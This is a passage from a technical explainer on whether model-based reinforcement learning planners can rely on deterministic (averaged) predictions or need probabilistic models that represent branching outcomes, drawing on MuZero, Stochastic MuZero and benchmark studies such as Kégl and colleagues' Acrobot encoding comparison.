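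A more basic limitation is that a fixed sequence of actions can't respond to what the agent sees along the way. In Kudashkina and colleagues' three-state example, a deterministic latent model has to represent both possible outcomes of action A, state 2 and state 3, with a single latent state. Suppose the value output is trained only on data from an agent that always chose correctly after A, while the reward output is also trained on some extra runs with random actions. The value output then correctly learns 0.

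If the planner looks one step further, however, it uses the reward output to evaluate A and B from the combined latent state. In runs with random actions, each earned −2.5 on average. The search therefore returns 0 if it stops at the latent state and a less accurate estimate, −2.5, if it continues.

The result also depends on how the training data was collected. If the reward output were trained on data from the agent that chose at random only 10% of the time, almost all examples of action A would come from state 2 and almost all examples of action B from state 3. It would learn an average reward of −0.25 for both actions. This is a good forecast for an agent that will see the state before it chooses, but an agent that committed to A in advance would earn −2.5.

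The search can't find the plan "A in state 2, B in state 3" in either case, because it has one latent state and can choose only one action there. An agent that replans after each step will still choose correctly once it reaches state 2 or state 3. But it may never get there if the search undervalues the first action and chooses a different one.

Stochastic MuZero, a later version of the program, removes this limitation by separating the effect of an action from the random event that follows it. The model predicts probabilities for a set of learned outcomes, and the search creates a separate latent state for each outcome, so it can choose a different action in each state. This suits games such as backgammon and 2048, where the player sees the dice or the new tile before making the next move.

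### What the benchmarks found

The exact results cover only special cases, so researchers have also compared deterministic and probabilistic models on standard control tasks. The comparisons below date from 2018 to 2021.

Chua and colleagues tested four kinds of model in simulations of swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching, pushing and running. A single deterministic network did worst. A single Gaussian network and an ensemble of deterministic networks did better, and an ensemble of Gaussian networks did best on every task except the pole swing-up. These results favor probabilistic models, but overfitting explains the deterministic network's poor performance more simply than averaging does. The networks learned from fewer than 100 runs, and they argue that deterministic networks overfit when data is scarce.

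The experiments also varied how the planner used the predictions. One version fed only the average prediction into the next step, while others followed 20 random samples. The planning method made much less difference than the choice of model. So for these tasks, the average was nearly good enough for planning, even though training the network to predict a variance helped.

The average was less reliable when Chua and colleagues added noise to the robot's actions. With noise equal to 10% of the action range, the planner for the pole generally needed to track uncertainty through the rollout to get consistent results. Long rollouts also degraded the deterministic models more. But the added noise was Gaussian, so the experiment didn't test outcomes that split into separate branches.

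In *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*, Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) chose deterministic networks to model a simulated four-legged "ant" and a humanoid with 20 joints. They trained the networks by squared error over sequences of ten states, which is easier with deterministic models. They report that neither their own comparison nor a benchmark by Lutter and colleagues (2021) found a consistent difference between ensembles of deterministic and stochastic models for planning.

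Some of Byravan and colleagues' other results suggest why a better model might not improve the score. They gave a planner the simulator in place of a learned model and let it search from random actions. On a task where the humanoid had to reach a series of target poses, the planner scored 10, compared with about 730 for near-optimal behavior. No learned model could have helped much there, because the search failed even with perfect predictions. The model mattered more on the ant's walking task, where the same planner scored 780 with the simulator and 280 with a learned model, though we can't tell from these scores what kind of error the learned model made.

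### The same pendulum in two encodings

In the most informative of these comparisons, Kégl and colleagues kept the physics the same but varied whether the model needed to predict several branches. They used a noise-free simulation of Acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at the joint between its links. The reward is the height of the pendulum's tip, so the controller tries to swing the tip up and keep it there.

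In the "raw angles" version, the model predicts each angle as a number between −180 and 180 degrees. Zero means hanging straight down, so the number jumps between −180 and 180 when the upper link passes through the upright position, which is where a good controller takes it. In the "sincos" version, the model predicts the sine and cosine of each angle, which change smoothly there. Both versions take the same inputs, which include the angles and their sines and cosines.

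The planner tried 100 random sequences of ten actions at each step. The table gives the reward it eventually reached with each model, scaled so that 0% is the reward for random actions and 100% is the reward the same planner got with the true dynamics. The margins of error are about one percentage point or less.

| Model used by the planner | Raw angles | Sines and cosines |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic network, squared error | 70.3% | 96.3% |
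| Samples from a single Gaussian | 73.0% | 98.2% |
| Samples from an ensemble of Gaussians | 71.5% | 99.2% |
| Samples from a mixture of ten Gaussians | 96.3% | 97.7% |
| Mean of that kind of mixture | 70.9% | 98.6% |

With raw angles, the mixture is about 23 points ahead of every model in the table that can't represent separate branches. The last two rows isolate the effect of averaging, since they use the same kind of model and differ only in whether the planner uses samples or the mean. However, each planner collected its own training data, so the trained networks were not identical. The mixture also learned faster, reaching 70% of the best reward after 1,680 steps, compared with 3,960 when the planner used its mean and 5,660 for the deterministic network.

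Kégl and colleagues show an example in which the pendulum was balanced near the top and could fall either way. The mean of the mixture was an angle between the two ends of the range, which had zero probability under the mixture. The deterministic network trained by squared error predicted one end instead of averaging the two, but it was the wrong end. Because the true dynamics are deterministic, a flexible network can be trained to fit the exact location of the jump, and a small error in that location then puts the predicted pendulum on the wrong side. The network's low score on raw angles may therefore come partly from misplaced jumps and not only from averaging.

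The ensemble did badly on raw angles because each resampled dataset contains cases from both branches, so every network learns a broad distribution that covers both, instead of some networks learning one branch and some the other. The same reason applies to the ice.

With sines and cosines, the differences nearly disappear. The mixture and the ensemble each did slightly better with their mean than with samples, and the ensemble's mean scored 99.5%. Kégl and colleagues describe this advantage as consistent but not statistically significant. Sampling may have done slightly worse because they averaged only five sampled trajectories per action sequence, which adds some random error to the planner's comparisons.

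Encoding the angles as sines and cosines raised the deterministic network's score to 96.3%, the same as the mixture's score with raw angles. This worked because the branches came only from how the angles were written. Changing coordinates would not merge branches that are different outcomes, such as standing and falling.

The deterministic network trained by squared error scored about two points lower than the means of models trained to maximize likelihood, the probability they assign to the recorded outcomes. In a 2020 workshop version of the paper, Kégl and colleagues claimed that deterministic predictions could be optimal only if the model's training allowed the predicted variance to change with the state. The later scores support a milder version of this claim, because the deterministic network's 96.3% is still close to the best score.

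Their explanation is that predicting a variance acts as a kind of regularization and reduces the buildup of errors over several steps. On their harder dataset, the squared-error network explained 99.86% of the variation one step ahead and the mixture explained 99.91%. Ten steps ahead, the figures were 79% and 87%, though the 79% has a margin of error of 11 points. The gap might arise because a Gaussian loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance, which gives less weight to transitions that are hard to predict. But each type of network was tuned separately, and the networks differed in size and length of training, so the loss may not account for the whole gap.

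### What a tie between models means

A tie between deterministic and probabilistic models is evidence that the average is good enough for the tasks tested, but it is weak evidence about tasks with branches, which standard benchmarks seldom include. Their simulators usually follow deterministic physics and the model receives nearly the complete state, so most states and actions have only one possible outcome, and the average is that outcome. Acrobot shows how much this matters, because the same models could appear equivalent or 25 points apart depending only on how the engineer represented the angles.

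The type of probabilistic model matters too. In many comparisons, the "probabilistic" model is a single Gaussian, which can't represent separate branches either. On the ice, the matching Gaussian gives a 0.003% chance of falling, so a planner using it would calculate a cost of 10.03 for crossing, compared with 10 for a planner using the average. Both would mistakenly choose the ice, and a benchmark would show no difference between them.

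Rare failures also take many runs to show up in average scores. The cost of a single crossing of the ice has a standard deviation of 140, so the extra cost of 15 would reach twice its standard error only after about 350 crossings. A benchmark with ten or twenty runs per model could easily miss it.

More recent work deliberately includes the missing case. Predictions that keep the possible outcomes separate did better in Huang's obstacle experiment and in the traffic experiments by Porcher and colleagues and by Song and colleagues, all from 2026. But only Huang's experiment scored a planner's decisions, and its branches occurred far more often than a rare fall would.

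An engineer can test whether the average is good enough for a particular system without waiting for failures. They can train a model that represents several distinct outcomes, then have the planner choose actions twice from the same recorded states, once using the model's mean and once using its full distribution. If the choices agree, including in states where repeated trials have had different outcomes, the average is probably good enough for that planner and cost function. If they disagree, comparing the two choices' expected costs under the full distribution estimates how much worse it is to plan with the mean. The test only covers outcomes the model has learned, so a fall that never appears in the training data will not affect either choice.
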